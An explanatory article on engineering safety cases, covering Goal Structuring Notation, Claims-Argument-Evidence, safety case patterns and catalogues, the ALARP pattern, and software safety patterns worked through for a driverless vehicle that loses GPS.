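# Safety case patterns and argument fragments: linking stated rationale to certification evidence

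## Safety cases, certification evidence and goal structures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system prepares the safety case, and a regulator or other authority reviews it before deciding whether the system may enter service. Engineers who write safety cases tend to make the same arguments from project to project. In the 1990s, some began to record successful arguments as patterns, which are reusable structures with gaps for the details of a particular system. An argument fragment is a partial argument, kept with its evidence, that its author intends to join to a larger case.

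Suppose a manufacturer submits a new railway signalling system for approval. The certifier receives test reports, failure analyses, design reviews and audit records, and has to work out why they show that the system is safe. A test report does not normally explain what its results contribute to the safety of the whole system. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) reports that reviewers commonly met safety cases in which developers supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but did little to relate them to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at the argument. Kelly concluded that developers must supply both the evidence and an argument explaining how it shows that the system is safe, since an argument alone would be unfounded.

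### What a certifier needs to know

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements and may enter use. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how a new American airliner is certified. The Federal Aviation Administration consults the manufacturer and decides which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how to satisfy them. For software, the accepted route is DO-178C, an industry document that lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. In British defence, nuclear power and rail, developers must also supply this reasoning. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new systems in those sectors need a safety case before an authority will certify them.

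Definitions of a safety case differ in emphasis. For Kelly, it communicates an argument, which should be "clear, comprehensive and defensible". *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, defines it as "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument. This difference matters less than the qualifications attached to "safe", because both definitions require the argument and the evidence together. Calling a system "acceptably" safe requires someone to first set a tolerable level of risk, since absolute safety is unattainable. The environment must be stated because almost anything is dangerous when used wrongly; Kelly's example is a house brick.

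An assurance case is an argument that a system has some property, such as security or reliability, and a safety case is an assurance case for safety. A claim is a statement, true or false, that the argument tries to establish. Evidence is the test results, analyses, reviews or records that the author cites to support a claim. The rationale is the stated reasons why smaller claims or evidence support a larger claim. Developers of critical systems usually produce plenty of evidence, and the top-level claim is seldom in doubt, but the weak cases that Kelly describes lack the rationale.

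People often use "safety case" to mean a document, which can hide a missing argument. A typical safety case report has sections on scope, system description, hazards, risk assessment, safety analysis and the development process. Every section can be complete without the report offering a compelling argument. Kelly's point is that there is then a document called the safety case but no safety case. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines the report and the case separately. Under its definitions, the report contains the top claim and a complete index of the argument and evidence, from which a reader could assemble the case.

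### Goal Structuring Notation

Most safety cases have presented their arguments in ordinary prose, which can work well when the author writes clearly. Kelly reproduces an unclear passage from a real industrial safety case. To follow its argument about one hazard, the reader must carry forward assumptions from a section of one document, look up the hazard in a section of another, and then accept that operating limits "will need to be introduced". Two engineers could easily interpret the argument differently.

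Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) instead represents the argument as a diagram, called a goal structure. The diagram starts from a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which users of the notation maintain through the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body. Core GSN has six elements.

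| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a set of smaller claims supports a larger one | Argue by eliminating every hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | The fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Scope, a definition, or a reference to a document | The list of identified hazards |
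| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The list includes every credible hazard |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

Two relations connect the elements of a goal structure. "Supported by", a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a claim to the smaller claims, strategies or solutions beneath it, and from a strategy to further claims. "In context of", a line with a hollow arrowhead, links a claim or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it. A justification applies only to its own element, so an author who needs the same reason elsewhere has to state it or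 link it again. Adding symbols for options and unfilled gaps turns a goal structure into a pattern.

In a goal structure, the strategies, justifications and assumptions contain the rationale. The solutions point to evidence outside the diagram. Context specifies what the terms in a claim refer to, and is neither rationale nor evidence.

This arrangement leaves the least room for explanation at the bottom of the diagram. A strategy may lead only to goals, never to a solution, so an author cannot use one to explain the step from a test report to the claim directly above it. Within core GSN, the author can explain that step by attaching a justification to the claim, but justifications are optional. Strategies are optional too, even between one claim and another. Rushby accepts that an author may omit them as a kind of abbreviation, but warns that different readers may then supply different reasons.

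### A control system with three hazards

*Safety Case Patterns*, a York paper by Kelly and McDermid from the late 1990s, gives a small goal structure for a control system. The top claim is that the system is safe. Two claims support it: that the developer has eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they built the software to a level of rigour that suits those hazards.

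The hazard branch has two items of context. The first refers to the functional hazard analysis, a study that works through the system's functions and asks what harm could follow if each went wrong. The second refers to a set of tolerability targets. Under the branch there is one claim for each hazard:

- The developer has eliminated H1.
- The probability that H2 occurs is below one in a million per year.
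- The probability that H3 occurs is below one in a thousand per year.

The two limits allow very different numbers of occurrences. If they apply to each installed unit, a thousand units running for thirty years could produce about thirty occurrences of H3 and still meet the target. At the H2 limit, the same fleet would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of a single occurrence. The diagram includes a justification for the H2 limit, which is that one in a million per year is the limit for catastrophic hazards. It has no matching justification for H3, so readers have to consult the document of targets to find out why one in a thousand is tolerable.

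The evidence for the hazard branch consists of a fault tree analysis and formal verification. A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts can use it to calculate the hazard's probability, and the claims about H2 and H3 need this kind of support. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program has a stated property. It suits a claim like the one about H1, where the developer says that something can no longer happen.

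The software branch divides the system into a primary protection system, developed to integrity level 4, and a secondary one, developed to level 2. Integrity levels grade the rigour of development, and 4 is the most demanding. The branch relies on process evidence, meaning records that show the developers followed the practices for each level. These records concern how people built the software, unlike the fault tree, which concerns what the system might do. Kelly remarks that practitioners typically regard arguments from process as weaker than arguments about the product, though process arguments can add confidence alongside a direct argument.

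Later authors kept the example and revised its rationale. The original has no strategies or assumptions. The version that Rushby reprints from an earlier edition of the GSN standard has a strategy of arguing over each identified hazard, an assumption that the hazard list is complete, and a justification stating that the division of integrity levels is "correct and complete". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses the example to show how the diagram helps a reviewer, who can see that the primary system has level 4 and the secondary level 2, and can reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that those levels suit the hazards. The justification would not satisfy that reviewer, because it asserts the point in question without giving a reason.

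### Nuclear practice, Toulmin and a second notation

Safety cases are older than any notation for them. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry began writing them in the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. These early safety cases were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered changing to an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers found no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative. They responded with the structured safety case, which newly required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals.

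Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. A government committee under Lord Robens had recommended in 1972 that regulators set goals and leave the people who create risks to control them. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, traces the original concept to the Cullen report. The nuclear record shows that the practice began about thirty years earlier, although Piper Alpha did a great deal to spread it. Rushby adds that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the move to safety cases. That is encouraging, but the industry made other changes after the disaster, and the overall fall in accidents does not show how much was due to safety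 cases.

The theory came from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue in practice, in law and ethics as well as in science. In his scheme, a claim rests on grounds, the particular facts of the situation. A warrant is the general reasoning that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim, and backing is whatever makes the warrant trustworthy, such as the validation of an engineering law. Two groups turned this into engineering methods in the 1990s. Researchers at York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) early in the decade, drawing on Toulmin and on new goal-based ways of specifying software. Bishop and Bloomfield at Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which is still the main alternative to GSN.

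CAE has three kinds of node: claims, which are Toulmin's claims; evidence, which corresponds to his grounds; and arguments, which combine his warrant and backing. Its arrows run upwards from the evidence, the reverse of GSN, and its nodes have different shapes, but Rushby treats both differences as minor. The larger difference is that a CAE author has to put an argument node between a claim and its subclaims, and may explain there at length why the step holds, whereas GSN authors tend to rely on the diagram's layout to convey the reasoning. CAE's default is better for someone mainly interested in the rationale.

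Bishop and colleagues also sort arguments into three types. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, probabilistic arguments produce a number, and qualitative arguments rely on compliance with rules that are only indirectly linked to the property in question. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones. The control system has a deterministic argument in its formal verification, a probabilistic one in its fault tree and a qualitative one in its process evidence.

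### Why the support falls short of proof

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so true premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In the control system example, even if H1 is gone, H2 and H3 are within their limits, and the software teams followed the right processes, as the original diagram claims, the system could still be dangerous because the hazard analysis might have missed a fourth hazard. The later version rules this out by assuming that the hazard list is complete, but that assumption is open to doubt and, by definition, has no support in the argument.

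The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard defines an assurance case as providing a "convincing and sound argument", and explains that a sound argument has only true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Few real safety cases would pass that test if an assessor applied it literally. Yet the standard also allows for uncertainty in the inferences, context and evidence, and advises authors to assert their claims only to a specified level of confidence. One way to reconcile the two positions is to write the uncertainty into the claim, as Kelly and McDermid do when they claim a probability for H2 rather than its absence. Rushby and Bloomfield have since tried a stricter remedy, Assurance 2.0. As Stroud describes it, authors must make each step of the argument deductive and state the side-conditions on which it depends. Reviewers still have to decide whether those conditions hold.

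No notation settles whether the evidence in a safety case adequately supports its claims. The working group behind GSN states explicitly that drawing an argument does not establish its truth, and leaves the reader to judge the support. Rushby goes further, holding that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments.

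## What a safety case pattern contains

Engineers reused safety arguments long before anyone wrote patterns for them, usually by copying whatever still seemed to apply from the last project's safety case and changing the names. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, proposed that engineers instead write down a successful argument once, in general form, with notes on when and how to use it.

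In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid list six problems with copying arguments. Engineers miss opportunities for reuse because they are hard to spot. Reuse happens haphazardly, so a project manager cannot plan around it. A copied argument may not suit the new system, where an assumption that held for the old one may fail. Nobody tracks where an argument has been copied, so a faulty one can spread from project to project. Teams argue the same point in slightly different ways for no good reason, which makes it harder for a company to claim a mature process. The company also has nowhere to record what its best authors have learned. Unsuitable and untraceable arguments can endanger people, while the other problems mainly waste the developer's time and money.

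### From courtyards to safety arguments

The idea of a pattern came from the architect Christopher Alexander, who compared places people enjoyed with places they avoided and tried to write down the principles behind the difference. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a good courtyard has people passing through it, something to look at while sitting, such as a fountain, and an opening that lets in light and a view. People have no reason to enter a courtyard with three solid walls and no second exit.

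Software designers took up Alexander's idea and added a standard format for describing each pattern. The most popular format, by Erich Gamma and three co-authors, had thirteen headings, and Kelly and McDermid adopted it for safety arguments. They wanted to give engineers examples to adapt, rather than fixed rules or whole safety cases to reuse. Some of their patterns are broad, such as dividing the argument for a system's safety by function. Others cover a single step, such as what an engineer may infer from a certain kind of evidence. A pattern about integrity levels can be used in different industries, but one about a nuclear regulator's principles is useful only in the nuclear industry.

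Kelly and McDermid call an argument "successful" if it is correct, comprehensive and convincing. A regulator's approval shows that an argument convinced someone, but it is weaker evidence that the argument was correct. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed about two decades of work and found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about a system's safety.

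### Symbols for the gaps

A pattern's diagram uses the ordinary elements of GSN, plus symbols for what the user must still decide. The meanings below come from version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's GSN standard.

| Symbol | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Words in curly brackets | Inside an element | A placeholder for a detail of the real system, such as {System X} |
| Small triangle | Bottom of an element | Uninstantiated: the user still has to replace the placeholder |
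| Hollow diamond | Bottom of an element | Undeveloped: the user still has to supply the supporting argument |
| Triangle over a hollow diamond | Bottom of an element | Both uninstantiated and undeveloped |
| Solid ball | On a connecting line | Multiplicity: repeat the part below as often as the label requires |
| Hollow ball | On a connecting line | Option: include the part below or leave it out |
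| Solid diamond | Where a line branches | Choice: use some of the alternatives, such as "1 of 3" |

A solid ball without a label now means one or more. In a 2015 NASA report, also called *Safety Case Patterns*, Denney and Pai worked from the first version of the standard and took the ball to mean zero or more. Two readers can therefore disagree about whether the same drawing requires at least one claim. The Safety Critical Systems Club publishes an online catalogue of 24 older patterns and warns that some of them need updating to match the latest version of the standard.

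The functional decomposition pattern is a simple example from Kelly and McDermid. Its top claim is that {System X} is safe. The strategy is to argue that every safety-related function of the system is safe, and a context refers to the list of those functions. A solid ball labelled *n*, the number of functions on the list, leads to the claim that {Function Y} is safe. The user must also support either the claim that the functions are independent or the claim that their interactions are not hazardous.

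Suppose {System X} is a level crossing with three such functions: lowering the barriers, flashing the warning lights and holding trains at a signal. The claim about {Function Y} becomes three claims, one for each function. If the lights and the barriers share a power supply, the author can hardly claim that the functions are independent and has to show that their interactions are harmless, including a power failure that disables both. Someone writing from scratch could easily argue for the three functions and forget the interactions. The pattern already includes a claim about the interactions, which is needed to argue from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole.

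### The written description

Kelly and McDermid insist that a pattern needs a written description as well as a diagram. The description must state the pattern's purpose and where engineers should and should not apply it. Without this, they expect "ignorant and inappropriate use". They published the functional decomposition pattern without a full description, so it is incomplete by their own rule. A full description might warn, for instance, that the pattern does not cover harm unrelated to any function, such as a corroded barrier falling on a pedestrian.

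The GSN standard keeps the rule. It leaves the format to the author but lists twelve topics that a description should address:

- Name: a label that conveys the main argument, with any aliases.
- Intent: what the pattern is meant to achieve.
- Motivation: why its author created it, perhaps because developers often argued the point badly.
- Structure: the diagram.
- Participants: an explanation of each element in the diagram.
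- Collaboration: how the elements work together, especially where the diagram does not make this obvious.
- Applicability: the circumstances that suit the pattern, its underlying assumptions and the information a user needs.
- Consequences: the work that remains after someone has applied the pattern.
- Implementation: the order of work, with hints, pitfalls and terms that users might misread.
- Examples: illustrations of typical and, ideally, unusual applications.
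- Known uses: references to real applications.
- Related patterns: for instance, patterns with the same intent for a different context.

The applicability topic addresses Kelly and McDermid's concern about copying arguments where they don't fit. The known uses topic could help trace faulty arguments, but only if someone keeps the list up to date, and the standard classes it only as useful.

Much of a pattern's rationale is in the participants and collaboration sections of its description. If a developer fills in the diagram and submits it without the description, the certifier won't see that rationale unless the developer also writes it into strategies and justifications. The risk is considerable with the pattern that Kelly and McDermid document in full, because its diagram contains claims, contexts and one reference to evidence, but no strategies or justifications.

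### Ten hazards and 23 claims

That pattern concerns risks that a developer has reduced "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In 1992, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, divided risk into three regions, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP, which Gleirscher and Kugele explain to mean that reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. In the pattern, the top region is labelled intolerable, the middle tolerable and the bottom negligible.

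Suppose the maker of an industrial press has logged ten hazards and rated one intolerable, five tolerable and four negligible. The intolerable hazard is that the press closes on an operator's hand. The maker first fills in the contexts, which are the hazard log and the definitions of the three levels and of "disproportionate" expense.

The top claim is that the maker has addressed the system's hazards according to the ALARP principle. Three claims support it: that no intolerable risks are present, that all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining risks are negligible. The log would be sufficient evidence for the first claim if it had never contained an intolerable risk. It contains one, so the maker has to claim to have eliminated the hazard or reduced its risk. The maker fits a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand crosses a beam, and claims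 to have reduced the risk to a tolerable level. There are now six tolerable hazards, and each needs three claims.

| Claim that needs support | Number | Evidence for the press |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has reduced the intolerable risk to a tolerable level | 1 | A new risk assessment of the modified press, set against the definition of "tolerable" |
| The hazard is necessarily present, because of some benefit | 6 | The reason why the press cannot do its job without the hazard, such as the force needed to shape metal |
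| The maker has taken measures to reduce the risk | 6 | A statement of the measures, with installation and test records for items such as the light curtain |
| Further reduction would require disproportionate expense | 6 | The other options, with their costs and benefits, set against the definition of "disproportionate" |
| The risk is negligible | 4 | A risk analysis, probably based on how likely the hazard is |

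The total is 1 + 18 + 4 = 23. The complete structure has 34 claims, but 11 rest on other claims: the top claim, the three directly below it, the claim that the maker has addressed the intolerable hazard, and one ALARP claim for each of the six tolerable hazards.

Readers need the description to get this count right. The diagram's label on the tolerable branch refers to the number of hazards that the log rates as tolerable, which was five at the start. The description adds that a hazard reduced from intolerable to tolerable needs the same treatment as the other tolerable hazards. A reader who missed this would stop at 20 claims and would never have to ask whether the maker could have reduced the worst risk further.

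The definitions also affect the amount of work. If the maker redefined "negligible" to include two of the five tolerable hazards, the total would fall from 23 claims to 19 without making the press any safer. Kelly and McDermid expect the definitions to come from regulators, standards or investigations by safety engineers, including discussions with customers. A certifier has more reason to check definitions that the developer chose.

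The claims about disproportionate expense are likely to be the hardest to support. Suppose that a robot loader costs £400,000, lasts twenty years and cuts the yearly probability of a crushed hand from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. On average, it would prevent 0.02 injuries over its life, at a cost of £20 million per injury prevented. Whether that is disproportionate depends on a definition that the pattern leaves blank. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a company must implement every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable, and may not choose a less protective one because it is much cheaper. The maker's evidence therefore has to cover the full range of options, not only the robot. It can also go out of date, since new technology may make a higher standard practicable.

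The list of hazards is only context, as in the original control system diagram, and the 23 claims do not include one that the list is complete. A careful user would add that claim, with an argument to support it.

The documentation of this pattern has mistakes. According to the implementation notes, the log can be sufficient evidence if no "tolerable" risks were ever present, but Kelly and McDermid must mean "intolerable". The notes also list elimination among the claims for each tolerable risk, although a hazard cannot be both eliminated and necessarily present. The entry for examples is "TBD". These mistakes matter more in a pattern than in a single safety case because every user may copy them.

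### Patterns and templates

Under version 3 of the GSN standard, a template is a pattern that leaves the author no argument to write. Its diagram may contain placeholders, but the author fills them all and settles every repetition, option and choice by supplying data, usually in a table. A published template must not contain undeveloped elements, and each branch must end in evidence or in something the author presents elsewhere in the argument. The ALARP pattern is not a template, because it leaves 23 claims open even after the maker has entered the names of all ten hazards.

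Templates are useful when an argument is very repetitive. In an aircraft software example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a diagram contains placeholders and a table lists the values that fill them. The fuel control software can contribute to fuel starvation in three ways and to fuel exhaustion in two, so one branch of the diagram and five table rows replace five written-out claims. The developer may deliver the diagram and table together, and only then can placeholders remain in a finished safety case. The rows for the brake control software list three hazards but have "TBD" in place of the software's contributions, which would be invalid in a published argument. A blank cell is harder to judge because a reviewer may not know whether the author left it empty on purpose.

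Many authors use "pattern" and "template" more loosely than the standard does. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) defines a pattern as a model or template with placeholders. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) presents templates and then illustrates each one with patterns, which nearly reverses the relationship in the standard.

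### The catalogues

Kelly published the first catalogue in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* describes it as a cross-section of useful solutions for unconnected parts of arguments, with nothing specific to software. The thesis catalogue includes the ALARP pattern, a pattern for what a fault tree can support, and one for compliance with a safety principle of Britain's naval nuclear programme. According to Denney and Pai, Kelly withheld the other patterns for nuclear safety principles because the material was classified.

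Weaver's 2003 catalogue has twelve software patterns designed to connect into a single argument. Hawkins and Kelly found them too rigid for novel technologies and too narrowly focused on known failures, and wrote the York software catalogue partly in response. Ye's 2005 catalogue covers software that a developer buys ready-made. Some of its patterns argue that the evidence is adequate for the claim it supports, a step that core GSN leaves largely unexplained.

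Luo, Li and van den Brand, in *A Categorization of GSN-based Safety Cases and Patterns*, sorted 73 patterns from eight publications, including 11 from Kelly, 12 from Weaver and 21 from Ye. Their table has 42 patterns for arguments about the product and 21 for arguments about the development process. Only two are for justifying confidence in evidence, and none is for justifying confidence in the inference from smaller claims to a larger one, so a developer looking for help with rationale would have found few patterns devoted to it. Luo and colleagues suggest that pattern authors may have covered such reasons within the safety arguments themselves.

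Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) tried to bring the scattered patterns together in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*. They examined 31 publications, rejected duplicates and patterns that suited only one industry, and entered the remaining 45 into a software tool by hand. Very few patterns, among them the ALARP pattern, had appeared in more than one catalogue. This is partly because the catalogues have different purposes, but different names may also hide some of the overlap. For example, Denney and Pai give three of Weaver's patterns alternative titles that match patterns from a later York report, and the online catalogue lists all six separately.

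The quality of the descriptions varies widely. Of the 45 patterns, 20 come from sources that use the full set of headings and 5 from a source that uses about half of them. Another 18 come from sources that provide only a diagram, and Kelly and McDermid would not accept these as patterns. The remaining two have a diagram and examples. The tool's notation requires a strategy between one claim and the next, and a rationale for each strategy. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz had to add these wherever the GSN originals lacked them, so some of the reasoning in the online catalogue is their own.

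They then tried the catalogue on a published assurance case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The case had about 750 elements and no explicit patterns. One of the patterns they introduced required definitions of the pump's intended use and intended environment, neither of which was explicit in the original. They chose both the case and the patterns, so this was more a demonstration than an independent test. The omission was still serious, because any claim that the pump is safe depends on how and where it is meant to be used.

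## How software safety patterns lead from a hazard to evidence

Software can harm people only through the system it controls, so an argument about its safety has to start from that system's hazards. The York software catalogue by Hawkins and Kelly sets out the steps from those hazards to the evidence. Four of its patterns connect to form a single argument, and a fifth helps authors organise a large one. Researchers at York first issued most of the patterns in 2009, in best-practice guidance for British defence projects. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, summarises that guidance. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists the patterns online as "tiered" because the argument moves down through the levels of the software's design.

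### From the top claim to the evidence

The high-level pattern begins with the claim that {software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}. Its contexts describe the software, the system and the operating conditions. If a safety case for the whole system deals with software in one place, the author can start one step lower, with the claim that the software's contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable. The author then makes a claim for each hazard and, under it, a claim for each way the software could contribute to that hazard. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, give the example of an aircraft that displays the wrong altitude. The software could cause this by supplying an incorrect value or by failing to pass a value on, so this hazard leads to two claims.

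Like the revised control system example, the pattern assumes that the list of hazards is complete, and engineers should defend that assumption in the argument for the whole system. The author must also claim that the list of software contributions is complete and correct, and support that claim in a separate module of the argument. The support usually concerns the rigour of a fault tree that includes software failures among its basic causes. The pattern does not explain how to find those causes. Hazard identification relies on expert knowledge, with aids such as guide words and lists of failure types (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017, *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*).

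The software contribution pattern continues from each of these claims through the design tiers, the levels of detail at which engineers design the software. One project might have tiers for the software requirements, architecture, classes and source code, while another might have only two. Each tier has its own safety requirements, and the author claims that the design addresses every one. The author must support each claim by presenting evidence at the current tier that the software meets the requirement, by showing how more detailed requirements address it at the next tier down, or both. If the argument moves down a tier, the same structure applies again, which the pattern's diagram shows as a loop, but in a finished argument the author writes out each repetition.

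Two side claims at each tier justify arguing from that tier's list of requirements. The first is that the list preserves what the tier above required. The requirement identification pattern supports this claim. Engineers can preserve a requirement by writing more detailed ones or by making a design decision, such as adding a redundant component or separating two programs so they cannot interfere. The second side claim is that the developer has managed any new dangers that arise at this tier. The hazardous contribution pattern divides it into a claim that the design work introduced no hazardous errors and a claim that the requirements address every hazardous failure the developer has identified. The argument for the claim about errors can draw on the design process, the design itself, or both.

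The fifth pattern lets an author group requirements, for example by architectural component. Grouping makes a long argument easier to manage but does not change how the author supports each requirement.

The catalogue ends with the claim that evidence demonstrably satisfies a given requirement. Hawkins and Kelly deferred detailed guidance on supporting that claim to future work.

### What the developer must show at every tier

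Together, the patterns require the developer to show four things at each tier. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly describe accidents and incidents that illustrate what can happen when one of the four is missing.

| What the developer must show | Pattern | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets its safety requirements | Software contribution | Mars Polar Lander, 1999: inadequate testing missed an error that probably shut down the descent engines too early |
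| The requirements are appropriate for this tier and traceable to the tier above | Requirement identification | Airbus A320 at Warsaw, 1993: the braking software followed its detailed requirements, but these did not cover the conditions of the landing |
| The design work has not introduced hazardous errors | Hazardous contribution | Patriot missile battery, first Gulf War: a number conversion lost precision, and the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers |
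| The developer has assessed and mitigated hazardous failures | Hazardous contribution | Boeing 777, 2005: a restart cleared the record of a failed accelerometer, and the software relied on it when the back-up failed too |

The Warsaw accident shows why it is not enough for software to meet its requirements. The original safety requirement, which was sound, prohibited the aircraft from deploying its spoilers or reversing its engines' thrust until it was on the ground. The software designers had to define "on the ground" in terms that a computer could check. In simplified form, the spoilers would deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Thrust reversal depended on the weight condition alone.

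The crew expected a crosswind and landed the aircraft banked to the right, so only one landing gear carried weight. Its wheels slid on the wet runway and did not spin up to 72 knots. The software therefore held back both systems while the aircraft ran out of runway, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software would have passed tests against the detailed requirements. A record tracing those requirements to the original one would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for an argument that the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original, as well as a record of where they came from.

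The catalogue lets authors leave out one of the two side claims at a given tier, or replace it with an assumption, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that an assumption significantly reduces confidence in the argument. They direct authors to another pattern for justifying such decisions. The 2009 guidance includes that pattern, but the later catalogue only refers to it. According to the catalogue's notes on the hazardous contribution pattern, users should also support three claims that do not appear in its diagram.

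Completing the patterns does not guarantee a sufficient argument. Menon and colleagues point out that a gap in knowledge may hardly matter in one system but be intolerable in another, so developers must adapt the patterns each time they use them.

### A driverless vehicle that loses GPS

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues report on applying the patterns to the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself. The prototype followed an off-road route marked by GPS points, chose the best path within a corridor and avoided static objects. It belonged to a larger military system that included an unmanned aircraft and ground control units.

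If the Wildcat lost its GPS signal, it could estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means adding measured movements to the last known position. The vehicle combined measurements from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, with data from other sensors such as lidar. The estimate would become less accurate over time, and in a long tunnel the error could grow without limit.

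The team chose a single problem, a collision after the loss of GPS, and broke down the requirements as follows:

- SR2: while moving, the vehicle avoids collisions with objects.
- SR2-4: if the vehicle loses GPS, it maintains its last good path until the signal returns.
- SR2-4-1: during a momentary loss, the software takes its position from the inertial unit and continues to plan new paths.
- SR2-4-2: if the loss lasts longer than 30 seconds, the software brings the vehicle to a halt.

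Five other requirements at the same level as SR2-4 also support SR2. Three limit the vehicle's speed so that it has time to stop, steer around an object or plan a new path. Another covers the return of GPS, when the vehicle's estimated position may turn out to be wrong. The last requires an emergency stop if the vehicle cannot keep to a planned path.

When the team tried to fill in the pattern, they found that they had nothing to put in the placeholder for the software contribution. Engineers normally write a safety requirement as something the system must do, whereas the pattern needs a description of what the software could do wrong. SR2-4 did not even specify whether hardware, software or both should keep the vehicle on its path. The team therefore restated it:

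- Hazard: the vehicle collides with a static object.
- Software contribution: the software fails to plan a safe path when the vehicle loses GPS.

The new wording is much more useful to engineers than "Maintain last good path" because it names a specific failure to investigate. They can identify possible causes of a path planner failure, such as a poor position estimate or a late response to the lost signal, and look for evidence about each one.

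The restatement also narrows the argument from all objects, which SR2 covers, to the static objects in the hazard, which were the only kind the prototype could avoid. A complete safety case would need a separate argument about people and moving vehicles.

SR2-4 also doesn't match the requirements below it. It requires the vehicle to maintain its last good path until GPS returns, but SR2-4-1 requires the software to plan new paths, and SR2-4-2 requires the vehicle to stop. Either response may be safer than continuing along the old path, but someone applying the requirement identification pattern would still have to either correct SR2-4 or explain how the lower requirements preserve its intent.

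### Why the halt needs its own argument

Hawkins and colleagues noted beside SR2-4-1 that dead reckoning could itself let the vehicle drift into a known object that its planned route avoided. The inertial data also becomes unreliable if the vehicle skids. The time limit matters because position error grows with the square of time. If the unit measures acceleration with a constant, uncorrected error *a*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the estimate off by 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and by 450 metres after five minutes.

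The halt therefore limits the danger from drift, but the team noted that a stationary military vehicle might fall into enemy hands or become "lost" to the unmanned aircraft accompanying it. If it stops in a tunnel, the signal cannot return and the vehicle might be unable to continue its mission. The hazardous contribution pattern calls for further requirements where a design decision creates a new hazard, but the published extract contains none for the halt. The hazard list may also cover only collisions and omit capture, in which case the engineers responsible for the whole system would have to decide whether to add it.

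The team deliberately stopped where they would normally have presented evidence. They had broken the requirements down further, to individual program functions and variable declarations, but published only an extract. They also left out other work that a full safety case would need, because they lacked the technical information or considered the work unrelated to the part they were studying.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, describe what different kinds of evidence can support. Tests show what the software does in the cases that engineers try. Analysis can cover every input, but it depends on an accurate model. Testing has no role in showing that a detailed requirement correctly captures the one above it, which calls for analysis or review. On that basis, the two lowest requirements in the extract would need evidence along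 these lines:

| What the developer must show | Evidence for dead reckoning (SR2-4-1) | Evidence for the halt (SR2-4-2) | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software meets the requirement | Tests that cut off GPS and compare the estimated position with the true one | Timed tests with losses just under and just over 30 seconds | No test results |
| The requirement is appropriate and traceable | Analysis comparing the drift with the clearance around obstacles | Analysis showing that 30 seconds is short enough | The links up to SR2, but no analysis of drift and no reason for choosing 30 seconds |
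| The design has no hazardous errors | Review and analysis of the code that switches to inertial data | Review and analysis of the timer and the stop command | No reviews or code analysis |
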